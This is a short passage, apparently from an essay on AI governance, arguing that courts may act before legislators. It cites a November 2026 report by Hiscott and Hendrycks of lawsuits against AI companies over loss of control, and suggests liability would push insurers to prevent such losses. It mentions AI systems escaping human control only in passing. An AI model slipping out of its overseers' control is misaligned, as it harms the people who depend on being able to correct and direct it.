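Courts may act before legislators do. In November 2026 Hiscott and Hendrycks reported new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. If developers have to pay, their insurers will have a reason to prevent such losses and a real case to study.
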